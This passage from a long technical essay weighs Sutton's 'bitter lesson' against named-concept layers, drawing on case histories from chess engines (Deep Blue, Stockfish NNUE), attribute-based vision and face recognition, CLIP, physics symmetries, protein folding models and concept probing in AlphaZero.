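These make 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 192 combinations per side, each with its own entry. If the file was near the enemy king, the entry could also add to the score for attacking that king, with a separate setting for games where the kings had castled on opposite sides. Deep Blue reduced this bonus as pieces left the board, because an exposed king matters less in an endgame.

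One exception was a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, which Campbell and colleagues call a "levering" pawn. Pawns capture diagonally, so the capture would move the pawn to an adjacent file and clear the rook's path. Deep Blue therefore treated the pawn as partly transparent and gave the rook about half the value of an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

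Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to "massive, deep search". The physicist Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, replies that Deep Blue was a hybrid, and the team's choices support him. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, the team decided that its search was good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. They left the code that divided the search among processors largely alone, although indirect evidence suggested it used only about 8 to 12% of the machine's potential. But they also more than doubled the number of chips, from 216 to 480, and made each one faster, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from knowledge.

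The team set most of the 8,000 values by hand but used automatic tools in two places. One tool compared the program's move choices with expert moves to adjust the values for pawns sheltering the king. The comparison showed that the hand-set values were systematically too low, so the team raised them before the match.

Twenty years later DeepMind's AlphaZero used no hand-made features. It started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, although researchers have since found many human chess concepts inside its network. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, it won 155 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and lost 6. The match showed that a top chess program no longer needed handwritten evaluation, but not how much handwritten evaluation had weakened Stockfish, because AlphaZero also searched differently and ran on specialised chips.

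Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on the computers of 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this. Sutton claims that general methods are ultimately the most effective, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. General methods took about twenty years to become the most effective in top-level chess.

### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

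Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers develop in public. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written in terms of chess concepts, and the developers tuned it by having versions of the program play each other in huge numbers of games. In August of that year they added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs, essentially which pieces stand on which squares, and passes its evaluation to the same search that had used the handwritten formula. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest. This made the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

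The developers measured the difference in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. If one player is rated *D* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

In the first test, the version with the network played 60,000 very fast games against the version without it. It won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, which corresponds to a lead of 93 Elo points. In a second test of 40,000 games, both versions had twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one, and the lead was 89 points.

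This is the cleanest comparison in any of the three fields. The two versions of Stockfish used the same search algorithm, time limit and kind of hardware, and they played enough games to reduce the statistical error to about two Elo points. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined about half as many positions per second, so the network's evaluation of each position had to be good enough to make up for a shallower search.

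The second test gave each side roughly sixteen times as much computation, and the network's lead in Elo points barely changed. But strong programs draw more often when they have longer to think, which brings their scores closer together. The network's ratio of wins to losses rose from 2.8 in the first test to 4.8 in the second, so it is unclear whether extra computation during play made the handwritten formula a greater handicap.

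Stockfish's developers announced that the next release, version 12, would win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. This result is less useful as evidence because they had also retuned the rest of the program to suit the network.

Stockfish's developers kept the handwritten formula at first. The Chessprogramming wiki records that, in the same month, they began using the network only when the two sides had fairly equal material, and the formula otherwise. The formula was faster, and a rough judgement is enough when one side is a queen ahead. This mixture gained about another 20 points, so for a while the best version of Stockfish used both.

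The developers removed the formula in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess. A lead of 250 points means an expected score of 81%. The gap had been about 90 points three years earlier. The bitter lesson would predict this growth, but part of it probably happened simply because the developers were now improving the networks and had little reason to work on the formula.

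Some of the experts' knowledge also reached the network through its training data. The network learned from evaluations of millions of positions, each obtained by searching some moves ahead. At the start, Stockfish ran these searches using the handwritten formula that the network later replaced.

### Readable features and hand-designed features

The hand-designed features that lost at ImageNet were not readable in the way that a concept layer is. People chose every step of the gradient histogram, but none of its 3,780 numbers stands for a leg, a wheel or anything else with an everyday name. An engineer can explain exactly how the program computed a number and still not know what it means for the answer. Replacing these features with learned ones therefore sacrificed very little legibility, so the result is almost no evidence of how much performance a system loses by being legible.

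In a smaller ImageNet contest that year, teams built systems to tell dog breeds apart. A team from the University of Jena included a feature that people could interpret, a dog's-head detector. It looked for circles that might be eyes or a nose, then for three circles that formed a triangle. The team admitted that it failed on dogs with dark fur, in bad light, or when the head was out of the picture. Their system came last of three, scoring 0.25 against 0.32 for the winners, who used only general-purpose descriptors such as SIFT. The two entries differed in too many other ways to blame the head detector for the result, but both used hand-designed features, so learned representations don't explain the gap.

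Chess evaluation terms were both hand-designed and readable. A player could look at Deep Blue's entry for a rook on an open file, understand it, and disagree with the number. Stockfish's switch to a network removed the named concepts, the handwritten code that detected them, and the formula that combined them. The network's lead of about 90 rating points is the combined effect of all three changes.

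| | Readable as concepts | Not readable as concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **People wrote the detectors** | Evaluation terms in Deep Blue and early Stockfish; the Jena head detector | Gradient histograms; SIFT |
| **Training produced the detectors** | Phonemes in statistical speech recognisers | Toronto's ImageNet network; Stockfish's network |

A concept bottleneck model belongs in the lower left of this table, and most of the famous defeats happened to systems in the top row. Stockfish's developers could have tested whether their chess concepts were at fault, or only the handwritten detectors and formula, by keeping the concepts and training a network to detect and combine them. Closing most of the 90-point gap would have pointed to the detectors and formula, while closing none of it would have pointed to the concepts. The speech recognisers are the only systems in the table that combined human-named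 concepts with learned detectors, and they stayed competitive for far longer than the others. Vision researchers had also begun to build systems of this kind, using named attributes such as stripes and paws, about three years before the Toronto network won.

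## Case history: recognising objects and faces by named attributes

In 2009, three groups of computer vision researchers published systems that described a photograph with named attributes, such as "striped" or "has paws", and then used that description to identify the object or face. People chose the attributes, and the systems learned to detect them through training. Concept bottleneck models revived this design with neural networks about ten years later, so the 2009 systems are the closest older precedent for a concept layer. Systems without named attributes eventually overtook the 2009 systems, but the choice of attributes was only one of several causes.

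### Recognising animals from a table

An ordinary classifier learns each class from examples, so it can't recognise an animal that is missing from its training photographs. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, addressed this problem with a table of animals and their attributes. Their program learned to detect the attributes in photographs of some animals. It could then recognise a new animal by finding the row of the table that best matched the attributes it detected. Researchers now call this task zero-shot recognition.

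The dataset, Animals with Attributes, contains 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The table gives each animal a value for each of 85 attributes. It comes from earlier research in cognitive science, according to ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009). Many of the attributes are colours or body parts, but some, such as "smelly", can't be seen in a photograph. The program trained on 40 of the animals and was tested on the other 10, including the leopard and the hippopotamus.

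The method, direct attribute prediction, trains a separate detector for each attribute. Given a photograph *x*, each detector produces a probability that its attribute is present. The program then gives every candidate animal *c* a score:

score(*c*) = ∏<sub>*m*</sub> *p*(*a*<sub>*m*</sub><sup>*c*</sup> | *x*) / *p*(*a*<sub>*m*</sub><sup>*c*</sup>)

*a*<sub>*m*</sub><sup>*c*</sup> is the table's entry, yes or no, for attribute *m* and animal *c*. The top of the fraction is the probability of that entry given the photograph, and the bottom is how common the entry is among the training animals. Dividing by the bottom gives more weight to unusual attributes, since a match on "spots" rules out more animals than a match on "furry". The ∏ means that the program multiplies the fractions for all 85 attributes. It then picks the animal with the highest score.

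Here is the calculation for two animals and three attributes, with invented numbers:

| Attribute | Probability from the detector | Share of training animals with it | Leopard | Hippopotamus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.7 | 0.2 | yes: 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 | no: 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| Furry | 0.9 | 0.6 | yes: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | no: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |
| Swims | 0.4 | 0.25 | no: 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 | yes: 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 |
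| **Score** | | | **4.2** | **0.15** |

The program answers "leopard", although it has never had a photograph with that label.

Guessing among the ten test animals would be right 10% of the time. Gao (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the method's accuracy as 40.5%. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, list the published figure as 41.4% and got the same result when they reran the method. An ordinary classifier reached 65.9%, according to Gao. A variant that first identified which training animals a photograph resembled, and then looked up their attributes, reached only 27.8%.

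In this task, the attributes let the program recognise animals that an ordinary classifier of the time could not, so the program would not have done better without them.

### Describing objects, with and without names

Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted a program that could describe even objects it could not name. They paid online workers to label about 12,000 objects from 20 classes with 64 attributes covering shape, parts and materials. The workers labelled each object separately, whereas Lampert and colleagues gave all leopards the same attribute labels.

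They collected 12 new classes for testing, including goats, centaurs and carriages. Given only a list of attributes for each new class, the program chose the right class 32.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

The researchers also found that their list of attributes was too short, since a cat and a dog could have all the same ones. Even when given the true attributes instead of the detectors' output, a simple classifier named only 74% of the objects correctly. Some of the error may have come from the classifier, which treated the attributes as independent.

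Their remedy was to add 1,000 attributes that had no names. Each was a detector for an arbitrary split of the data, such as cats on one side and dogs on the other. In today's terms, they turned a closed layer into an open one. They then compared the versions on the ordinary task of naming familiar objects, using the same kind of classifier each time:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Average accuracy per class |
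|---|---|---|
| Image features, with no attributes | 58.5% | 35.5% |
| Named attributes only | 54.6% | 28.4% |
| Named attributes only, with more selective detectors | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| Named and unnamed attributes | 59.4% | 37.7% |

The closed layer lowered accuracy by two to four points, and adding unnamed attributes restored all of it. The gap was wider when the program had few examples to learn from. To match the 32.5% accuracy it got from descriptions alone, the program needed about 8 photographs per class with image features, almost 100 with named attributes, and 3 with named and unnamed attributes together. These are small experiments on old image features, but they hold much more constant than the ImageNet contests did.

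### Faces: from 65 attributes to 128 numbers

Systems based on named attributes briefly held the record in face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The standard test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs of photographs. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained detectors for 65 attributes, including "male", "round jaw" and "bags under eyes". Each detector gives a face a score between −1 and 1.

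To compare two faces, the program calculates the difference and the product of their scores on each attribute. If the scores for "moustache" are 0.7 and 0.5, the difference is 0.2 and the product is 0.35. If they are 0.7 and −0.5, the difference is 1.2 and the product is −0.35, which is negative because only one of the faces appears to have a moustache. The program gives extra weight to scores near zero, then passes all 130 numbers to a final classifier, which decides whether the faces match.

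This method was right on 83.62% of pairs, compared with about 78.5% for the previous best system, so in 2009 adding named attributes improved accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues suspected that many clues to a person's identity are hard to put into words, so they built a second set of detectors, called similes, that compare parts of a face with those of 60 reference people. A simile might detect that a nose looks like Owen Wilson's. Similes needed no attribute labels. They scored 84.14%, too close to the attribute detectors' 83.62% to show that they were better. The two sets together scored 85.29%.

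Facebook's DeepFace network surpassed this result in 2014. It learned from 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 people and had no list of attributes (*DeepFace*, 2014). In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) reported a Google network trained on 100 to 200 million photographs.

| System | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Named attributes (Kumar and colleagues) | 2009 | 83.62% |
| Named attributes and similes (Kumar and colleagues) | 2009 | 85.29% |
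| Hand-designed texture features, as listed in *DeepFace* | 2013 | 95.17% |
| DeepFace | 2014 | 97.35% |
| FaceNet | 2015 | 99.63% |
| People who saw only the face (Kumar and colleagues) | 2009 | 97.53% |
| People who saw the whole photograph (Kumar and colleagues) | 2009 | 99.20% |

FaceNet led the 2009 system by about 14 points, but systems that also relied on hand-designed features had gained roughly 10 of those points before DeepFace. Features that people had designed without naming what they meant therefore surpassed named attributes before learned representations did.

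The last two steps fit the bitter lesson better. DeepFace still contained a hand-built component, a three-dimensional model used to turn the face in each photograph forwards. Without it, a single network's accuracy dropped to 94.3%. FaceNet omitted this component, trained on many more photographs, and made far fewer errors.

FaceNet describes each face with 128 numbers, only about twice as many as Kumar's 65 attributes. A short description was evidently enough to recognise a face when training determined what each number stood for. But FaceNet also had a deep network and far more data, and none of these papers reports how well Kumar's attributes would have worked with both.

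### Why attributes fell behind

The scoring formula for animals multiplies the evidence from each attribute as if the attributes were independent. In the worked example, "furry" favours the leopard over the hippopotamus by a factor of 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. If the detectors for "paws" and "claws" respond to the same patch of the photograph as "furry" and produce the same numbers, the leopard's advantage from that patch becomes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A misleading shadow could therefore outweigh a lot of sound evidence. *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes* (2022) describes the independence assumption as unrealistic. In *A Discriminative Latent Model of Object Classes and Attributes*, Wang and Mori (2010) relaxed it by modelling how attributes occur together, while keeping the named attributes.

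Correlation between attributes can also cause a detector to learn the wrong one. Almost every wheel in Farhadi's training photographs was on something metal, so a "wheel" detector could do well by detecting metal and then fail on a wooden carriage. The correlation between the true labels for "wheel" and "metal" was 0.71 in the training photographs but only 0.17 in the new classes, where the outputs of the "wheel" and "metal" detectors still had a correlation of 0.56. Farhadi and colleagues reduced this to 0.28 by choosing image features that could tell objects with visible wheels from objects of the same class without them, such as cars with and without visible wheels.

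This remedy requires labels for individual objects, which Animals with Attributes does not have. Its table gives every photograph of an animal the same attributes, so a close-up of a leopard's head counts as an example of "paws" and "tail". The training set has more than 24,000 photographs but only 40 distinct descriptions. If two attributes belong to exactly the same animals among those 40, their detectors are trained on identical labels, and more photographs of the same 40 animals can't teach them to tell the attributes apart.

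Many detectors were unreliable even when each photograph was labelled. In Kumar's system, the detector for "smiling" was right 95% of the time, but those for "round jaw" and "wavy hair" were right only 67% and 64% of the time. People don't always agree on such labels. When Farhadi and colleagues labelled the same objects themselves, they agreed with one another 84.3% of the time. Some attributes come in degrees. Parikh and Grauman (2011) argued that yes-or-no labels are inadequate for these and trained a program to rank photographs instead, for example by how much each person is smiling.

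To get more reliable labels, Kumar and colleagues accepted only those on which three workers agreed. Collecting about 125,000 of these labels took a month and nearly $5,000. A table that labels whole classes needs far fewer entries, 4,250 for the animals (50 classes × 85 attributes). But extending those 85 attributes to the roughly 21,000 categories in the full ImageNet would take about 1.8 million entries. Xian and colleagues had to leave direct attribute prediction out of their ImageNet tests because no such table existed.

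The comparison by Xian and colleagues also helps to separate the effect of the attribute list from the effect of how the program used it. They gave several methods the same image features, from a modern neural network, and the same table of 85 attributes. They also chose new test animals, because the network had already trained on six of the original ten. Direct attribute prediction scored 44.1%. Attribute label embedding, which does not train a separate detector for each attribute, scored 59.9%, and the best method scored 68.3%.

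Attribute label embedding computes 85 numbers from the photograph, multiplies each by the matching entry in an animal's row, and adds the results. Training adjusts the calculation only to give the correct animal the highest total. This raised accuracy by about 16 points without changing the list of attributes, although part of the gain may have come from using graded entries instead of yes or no. The numbers became harder to interpret, because training no longer pushed the number for "stripes" to track whether stripes were visible. The same happens in Koh's concept bottleneck model when λ is zero.

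Attribute-based systems also improved when they used learned features. On a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 102 attributes, direct attribute prediction rose from 22.1% with the original hand-designed image features to 38.9% with features from a neural network. The list of attributes was the same in both cases, so keeping it fixed did not prevent the system from benefiting from progress in image features.

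Most early tests did not reveal a more basic weakness in the method, because they let the program choose only among the unseen animals. When Xian and colleagues let it choose any of the 50 animals, direct attribute prediction recognised 88.7% of photographs of animals from its training set and 0.0% of photographs of the others. It almost always chose an animal from the training set. Attribute label embedding did better but still recognised only 16.8% of photographs of unseen animals.

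### Captions replace the table

Researchers could avoid writing a table of attributes if a computer could learn from text what each class is like. An early approach used word vectors, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. *DeViSE*, which *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2014) describes, learned to match photographs to these vectors, much as attribute label embedding matches photographs to rows of attributes.

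This approach could cover any class with a name, but it was not very accurate. Xian and colleagues reported results for nine methods with word vectors on about 20,000 unseen ImageNet categories. The best was right 0.96% of the time, nearly 200 times better than guessing. On the 500 of these categories with the most photographs, it reached 15.8%. For several years, a table of attributes remained more accurate wherever somebody had written one.

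In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training adjusts both networks on large batches of pairs so that each image's list is closer to the list for its own caption than to those for the other captions in the batch. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase such as "a photo of a leopard" for each possible class, and CLIP picks the phrase whose list is closest to the photograph's.

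CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories without using any of the labelled training photographs. This was about as accurate as a standard network from 2015 that had trained on all 1.28 million of them. By 2025 the best openly released models of this type, from Google and Meta, scored about 85%. In 2026 general-purpose AI models accept photographs, so a user can ask what an animal is without supplying a list of possible answers.

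"Unseen" had a stricter meaning in 2009. Lampert and colleagues kept every labelled photograph of a leopard out of training, while the 400 million captioned images used to train CLIP almost certainly include many leopards. In 2024 a group led by researchers in Tübingen and Cambridge found that models like CLIP recognise a concept better the more often it occurs in their training data, and that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples. Some of these models' apparent ability to recognise new things therefore comes from training data that already covered them.

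This is still a clear case of the bitter lesson. People had specified 85 attributes for 50 animals, and a general method replaced their table by learning from far more data with far more computation. The captions also contain human knowledge, but people wrote them for other purposes, and nobody had to decide in advance which distinctions would matter. Researchers have since added named concepts on top of CLIP by scoring images against short descriptions, although in some of these systems random words work nearly as well as the descriptions.

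### What attributes still did better

Attribute systems could do several things that ordinary classifiers of their time could not. Lecture slides from UT Austin (2016) list four ways people could use attributes: teaching a program a new category by describing it, searching for images, giving feedback during a search, and helping with recognition. *Attribute-Centric Recognition for Cross-category Generalization* (Farhadi, Endres and Hoiem, 2010) describes a system that could find kinds of animals and vehicles missing from its training data and infer properties such as their pose.

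The 2009 system could also report what was odd about a familiar object, such as an aeroplane with no visible wing. When it reported that an expected attribute was missing, it was right in 68.2% of 752 cases. It was less reliable about unexpected attributes, with 47.3% of 951 reports correct. For example, it wrongly reported horns on a bicycle because of the handlebars.

Models that combine images and text can now describe an unfamiliar object in much more detail than a list of 64 attributes allows, so most of this advantage has gone. The ability to correct a single attribute and know how the answer will change is harder to replace. Suppose the photograph in the worked example shows a hippopotamus in dappled shade. A user who notices the mistake can lower the probability of "spots" from 0.7 to 0.05. The leopard's score then falls from 4.2 to 0.3, the hippopotamus's rises from 0.15 to about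 0.48, and the answer changes to "hippopotamus", even though the score for "furry" is still wrong. When a model writes a description after naming an animal, correcting the description is not guaranteed to change the answer in a predictable way.

Correcting errors takes more work when attributes are correlated. If the detectors for "furry", "paws" and "claws" have all responded to the same shadow, correcting one leaves the other two wrong, so the user may have to find and correct all three.

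## What the case histories can and cannot prove

The case histories support the first premise of the argument against concept layers. In chess, speech and vision, general methods eventually overtook systems built on hand-specified content. The histories are much weaker evidence about why this happened, because the winning systems usually differed from the losing ones in several ways. Sutton also chose his examples to illustrate a lesson, so they may not be typical.

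### Several changes at once

Suppose a system with named concepts is right 80% of the time and a successor without them is right 95% of the time. If the successor also had more training data, more computation and a better learning method, all four changes may have contributed to the 15-point gap, and the two scores can't show how much each one contributed. Most of the comparisons in the record have this problem:

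| Comparison | Training data | Computation | Learning method | Named concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features and the Toronto network, ImageNet 2012 | Same | More | Different | None in either |
| Kumar's face attributes and FaceNet | Far more | Far more | Different | Removed |
| The table of animal attributes and CLIP | Far more | Far more | Different | Removed |
| Stockfish's formula and its network | Different | Same time per move | Different | Removed |
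| Farhadi's named attributes and plain image features | Same photographs | Similar | Same | Removed |

Only the last comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the named attributes. Using them lowered the score by two to four points, and adding unnamed attributes recovered the loss. One small experiment with image features from 2009 can't show how much legibility reduces performance in general, but it is a better guide than FaceNet's 14-point lead over Kumar's attributes.

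None of the contests rewarded interpretability. ImageNet's organisers counted errors and Stockfish's developers counted Elo points, so a team with two systems that scored equally well had no competitive reason to prefer the one that was easier to interpret. Named concepts could therefore have disappeared from the winning systems even if they did not hurt performance.

### Which cases Sutton chose

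Success is easy to measure in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition, as the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out. A chess game has a winner, and anyone can compare a transcript with what the speaker said. Learning methods need such a measure because training consists of improving a score. The post contrasts these fields with office work, where most organisations struggle to define what they want and employees find ways to game the metrics. The need for a clear measure limits how far the lesson extends, but it is a weak defence of concept layers in medical imaging or bird identification, where the answers are about as easy to score as ImageNet's.

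Nielsen also draws on more distant examples, such as operating systems and pocket calculators, which people program by hand. Another is integer factorisation, the problem of finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a large number, where he thinks human understanding has contributed far more than faster computers. The arithmetic supports him, since trying every possible divisor of a 250-digit number might take about 10<sup>125</sup> attempts, and a computer a million times faster would only reduce the work to the equivalent of 10<sup>119</sup>. In 2020 researchers factored a number of that size with a method based on a great deal of number theory. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, but they spread it over many machines.

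One objection is that these problems aren't AI. Nielsen replies that this would define AI as whatever resists handwritten solutions, which would make the bitter lesson true by definition. His example of operating systems is partly out of date, since language models now write a lot of software. But they write ordinary code, which runs without a neural network and which a programmer can read and correct. Tasks that need exact behaviour still rely on explicit code, even when a model writes it.

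Sutton's list also leaves out general methods that failed. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began the General Problem Solver, an ambitious attempt at general search. It could solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but realistic problems had too many possibilities for it to search. Researchers turned to expert systems partly because of failures like this. Sutton told Patel that people used to call search and learning "weak methods" because they didn't use human knowledge.

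Sutton could answer that the General Problem Solver came too early. That may be right, but he could also say of every hand-built system still ahead today that computation has not caught up with it yet, and then no case could count against the lesson.

### Hybrids, and a lesson without a date

Nielsen's complaint about the word "ultimately" matters in practice because hand-built parts stayed useful for decades in both speech recognition and chess. An engineer who needs a diagnostic system to work for the next five years learns little from knowing that something will eventually replace it. Nielsen concludes that hybrids of knowledge and computation often do better than either alone, and that people should decide case by case.

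Stockfish is still a hybrid. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* describes how it overtook Leela, a chess program that had learned from nothing but the rules, by putting a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's inside its own fast search. The post treats this as a counterexample to Sutton, but that is only partly fair, because search is one of the two general methods he recommends and Stockfish's evaluation is now learned. What humans still contribute is mostly in the search, such as rules about which moves to examine less. Stockfish's developers removed the part that used named chess concepts, so its success is good evidence for hybrids but doesn't support keeping human concepts in them.

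Patel suggested that language models could be a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. His explanation, which he said was speculative, was that people become locked into that knowledge. This is again an explanation about researchers' habits, and it gives no reason to expect that a network with a concept layer will learn any less from a larger dataset.

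### Human design that moved elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that human ingenuity remained in AI systems but had moved into their architectures, datasets and training procedures. One of his examples is a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in sunshine or shade, an ability called colour constancy, which the network lacked. Engineers might fix the problem with a much larger set of labelled pictures, but Brooks considers this "just as much building knowledge in" as adding a stage that corrects for the light.

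Labels do contain human knowledge, but errors in knowledge that engineers build into a system can be harder to correct. If engineers give a colour-correction stage a poor formula for street lighting, every later stage receives the wrong colours, and more training pictures may not fix this. A network that learns from labels can work out its own correction and improve it with more examples. A concept bottleneck model contains both kinds of knowledge, because its detectors can keep improving but its list of concepts is fixed.

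Brooks also observed that most learning problems needed a person to design a specific network. People now do much less design work for each new problem than they did in 2019, because the transformer, which Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, handles text, images and protein structures with fairly small changes.

Brooks's other main objection was cost. Some computer architects had told him that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and a self-driving car's computers already needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Nielsen accepted that the trend was slowing but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still improve another millionfold over the next few decades. He also expected organisations to spend many millions of dollars on training a network. They now spend far more, and by buying more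 chips they have increased training computation much faster than the speed of any one chip has grown. So the slowdown has not yet brought hand-built systems back, though Brooks's advice to count the total cost of a solution still applies.

### Structure that lasted, and structure that researchers dropped

Convolution is Brooks's best example of built-in design. Suppose a layer turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into another grid of the same size. If every output can depend on every pixel, the layer needs 50,176 × 50,176 weights, or about 2.5 billion. A convolution with a 3 by 3 filter needs only nine, which it reuses at every position. This design assumes that nearby pixels matter most and that a pattern useful in one part of the picture is useful everywhere in it.

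Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, describes the vision transformer of 2020, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. When trained on only the 1.3 million images of the standard ImageNet set, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but it set new records when trained on more than 300 million images. Nottingham concludes that scale can replace what designers used to build in.

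In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that convolutional networks trained on a similar scale to vision transformers matched them when given comparable computation. Convolution was no longer necessary, but it was not holding the networks back. A system can therefore drop a built-in structure that never imposed a loss floor, and the case histories rarely distinguish such structures from those that did.

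Symmetries in physics have lasted better. In lattice field theory, physicists study particles such as quarks by replacing space and time with a grid of points. Many different sets of numbers on the grid describe the same physical situation. If each point of a 10 by 10 grid allowed two equivalent settings, one situation could have up to 2<sup>100</sup> descriptions, about 10<sup>30</sup>. A network without the symmetry built in has to learn from examples that all of these have the same answer. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who calls some of these problems nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but workable once researchers build the symmetry in. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. These were brief remarks on Twitter, without measurements.

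In a more careful comparison from a neighbouring field, Breso-Pla, Greif and colleagues tested two models for analysing particle collisions. L-GATr has the symmetry of special relativity built in, while OmniLearn learned the structure of the data through large-scale training. The two performed about equally well on three difficult tasks, including the search for unusual events. Large-scale training could evidently substitute for building in this symmetry, which is far simpler than the one on the lattice, but building it in did no visible harm.

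There is a simple reason why it shouldn't. Write *T* for a change that makes no physical difference, such as rotating a molecule, and *h* for the network's prediction of, say, its energy. Building in the symmetry means requiring

*h*(*Tx*) = *h*(*x*)

for every input *x*. If the true answer never changes under *T*, this requirement excludes only networks that would be wrong somewhere. One of the people who commented on Brooks's post described the aim as finding knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and added that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

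Protein structure is a mixed case. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and its "triangle updates" revise each entry using the entries for the other two sides of a triangle. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 apart. The network has to learn how to use such facts, but the design puts the relevant entries together. AlphaFold 2 also had a final stage built so that rotating the protein rotated the output in the same way. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 replaced that stage with a more general one that learned from randomly rotated examples, but it kept the triangle updates.

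*SimpleFold* (2025), from researchers at Apple, went further and removed the triangle updates, the table of pairs and the built-in treatment of rotation. The model consists almost entirely of standard transformer blocks, although it still works from atoms to amino acids and back to atoms. *SimpleFold* reports results competitive with leading models. The model was trained largely on about nine million structures that earlier models had predicted, so it probably gained some of the benefit of AlphaFold's geometry through its training data, as Stockfish's network did from the old formula.

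Other developers have kept the triangles. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) presents faster code for running them in OpenFold3, an open model based on AlphaFold 3. This work is worthwhile because triangles take a lot of computation. For a protein of *N* amino acids, triangle attention compares *N* × *N* pairs of positions in each of *N* slices of the table. With 400 amino acids, that makes 64 million comparisons, compared with 160,000 for ordinary attention along the sequence. Sutton warns about this kind of complication in his third reason, and *SimpleFold* lists efficiency as one of the advantages of leaving the triangles out.

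Convolution, physical symmetries and triangle updates all describe relations that hold, at least approximately, for every input, and none of them lists what the world contains. A closed layer of bird attributes makes the much riskier assumption that nothing outside its list matters. Phonemes are an exception, since they are also a list of named content but lasted for decades. A language has only a few dozen sounds that distinguish its words, so the list was nearly complete and probably did little harm for that reason.

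Sutton has not been consistent about which domain knowledge should be built in. In his 2019 essay, he accepts convolution but advises against building in space or symmetries. In May 2026 he predicted that future textbooks would accept some good domain knowledge, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Two months later he told an audience in Shanghai that three-dimensional space and the laws of physics are merely the content of this particular world, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026). That may matter to someone looking for the principles of all possible minds, but a designer of protein models can safely assume three dimensions.

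### Human concepts that nobody built in

Sutton's second claim, that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, would be most damaging to concept layers if trained networks had internal representations unrelated to human concepts. AlphaZero is a good test case because it was trained without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a method called probing. Researchers run many positions through the network and record its internal activity. They also use a conventional chess program to calculate a human concept, such as king safety, for each position. They then look for a simple formula that predicts the concept from the activity, and test it on new positions.

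The method recovered many human concepts accurately, though AlphaZero's training had not rewarded it for playing or representing chess as people do. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the same stage of training, when the network's knowledge of openings was also developing fast. So chess players' existing concepts describe at least part of what a superhuman system learns. This weakens the claim that every simple way of thinking about the contents of a mind must fail.

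Successful probes for human chess concepts in AlphaZero do not show that it could play as well through a layer of those concepts. A probe shows that information is present in the network, not that the network uses it to choose a move. Nor do the probes show how much of the network's information those concepts leave out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network without starting from human names, then gave four of the world's top grandmasters positions illustrating each one. After studying examples, the grandmasters improved at finding AlphaZero's moves. People can evidently learn some concepts that they would not have listed beforehand, so a concept layer could be extended to include them, but a closed layer built from the chess vocabulary of 2017 would have excluded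 them.

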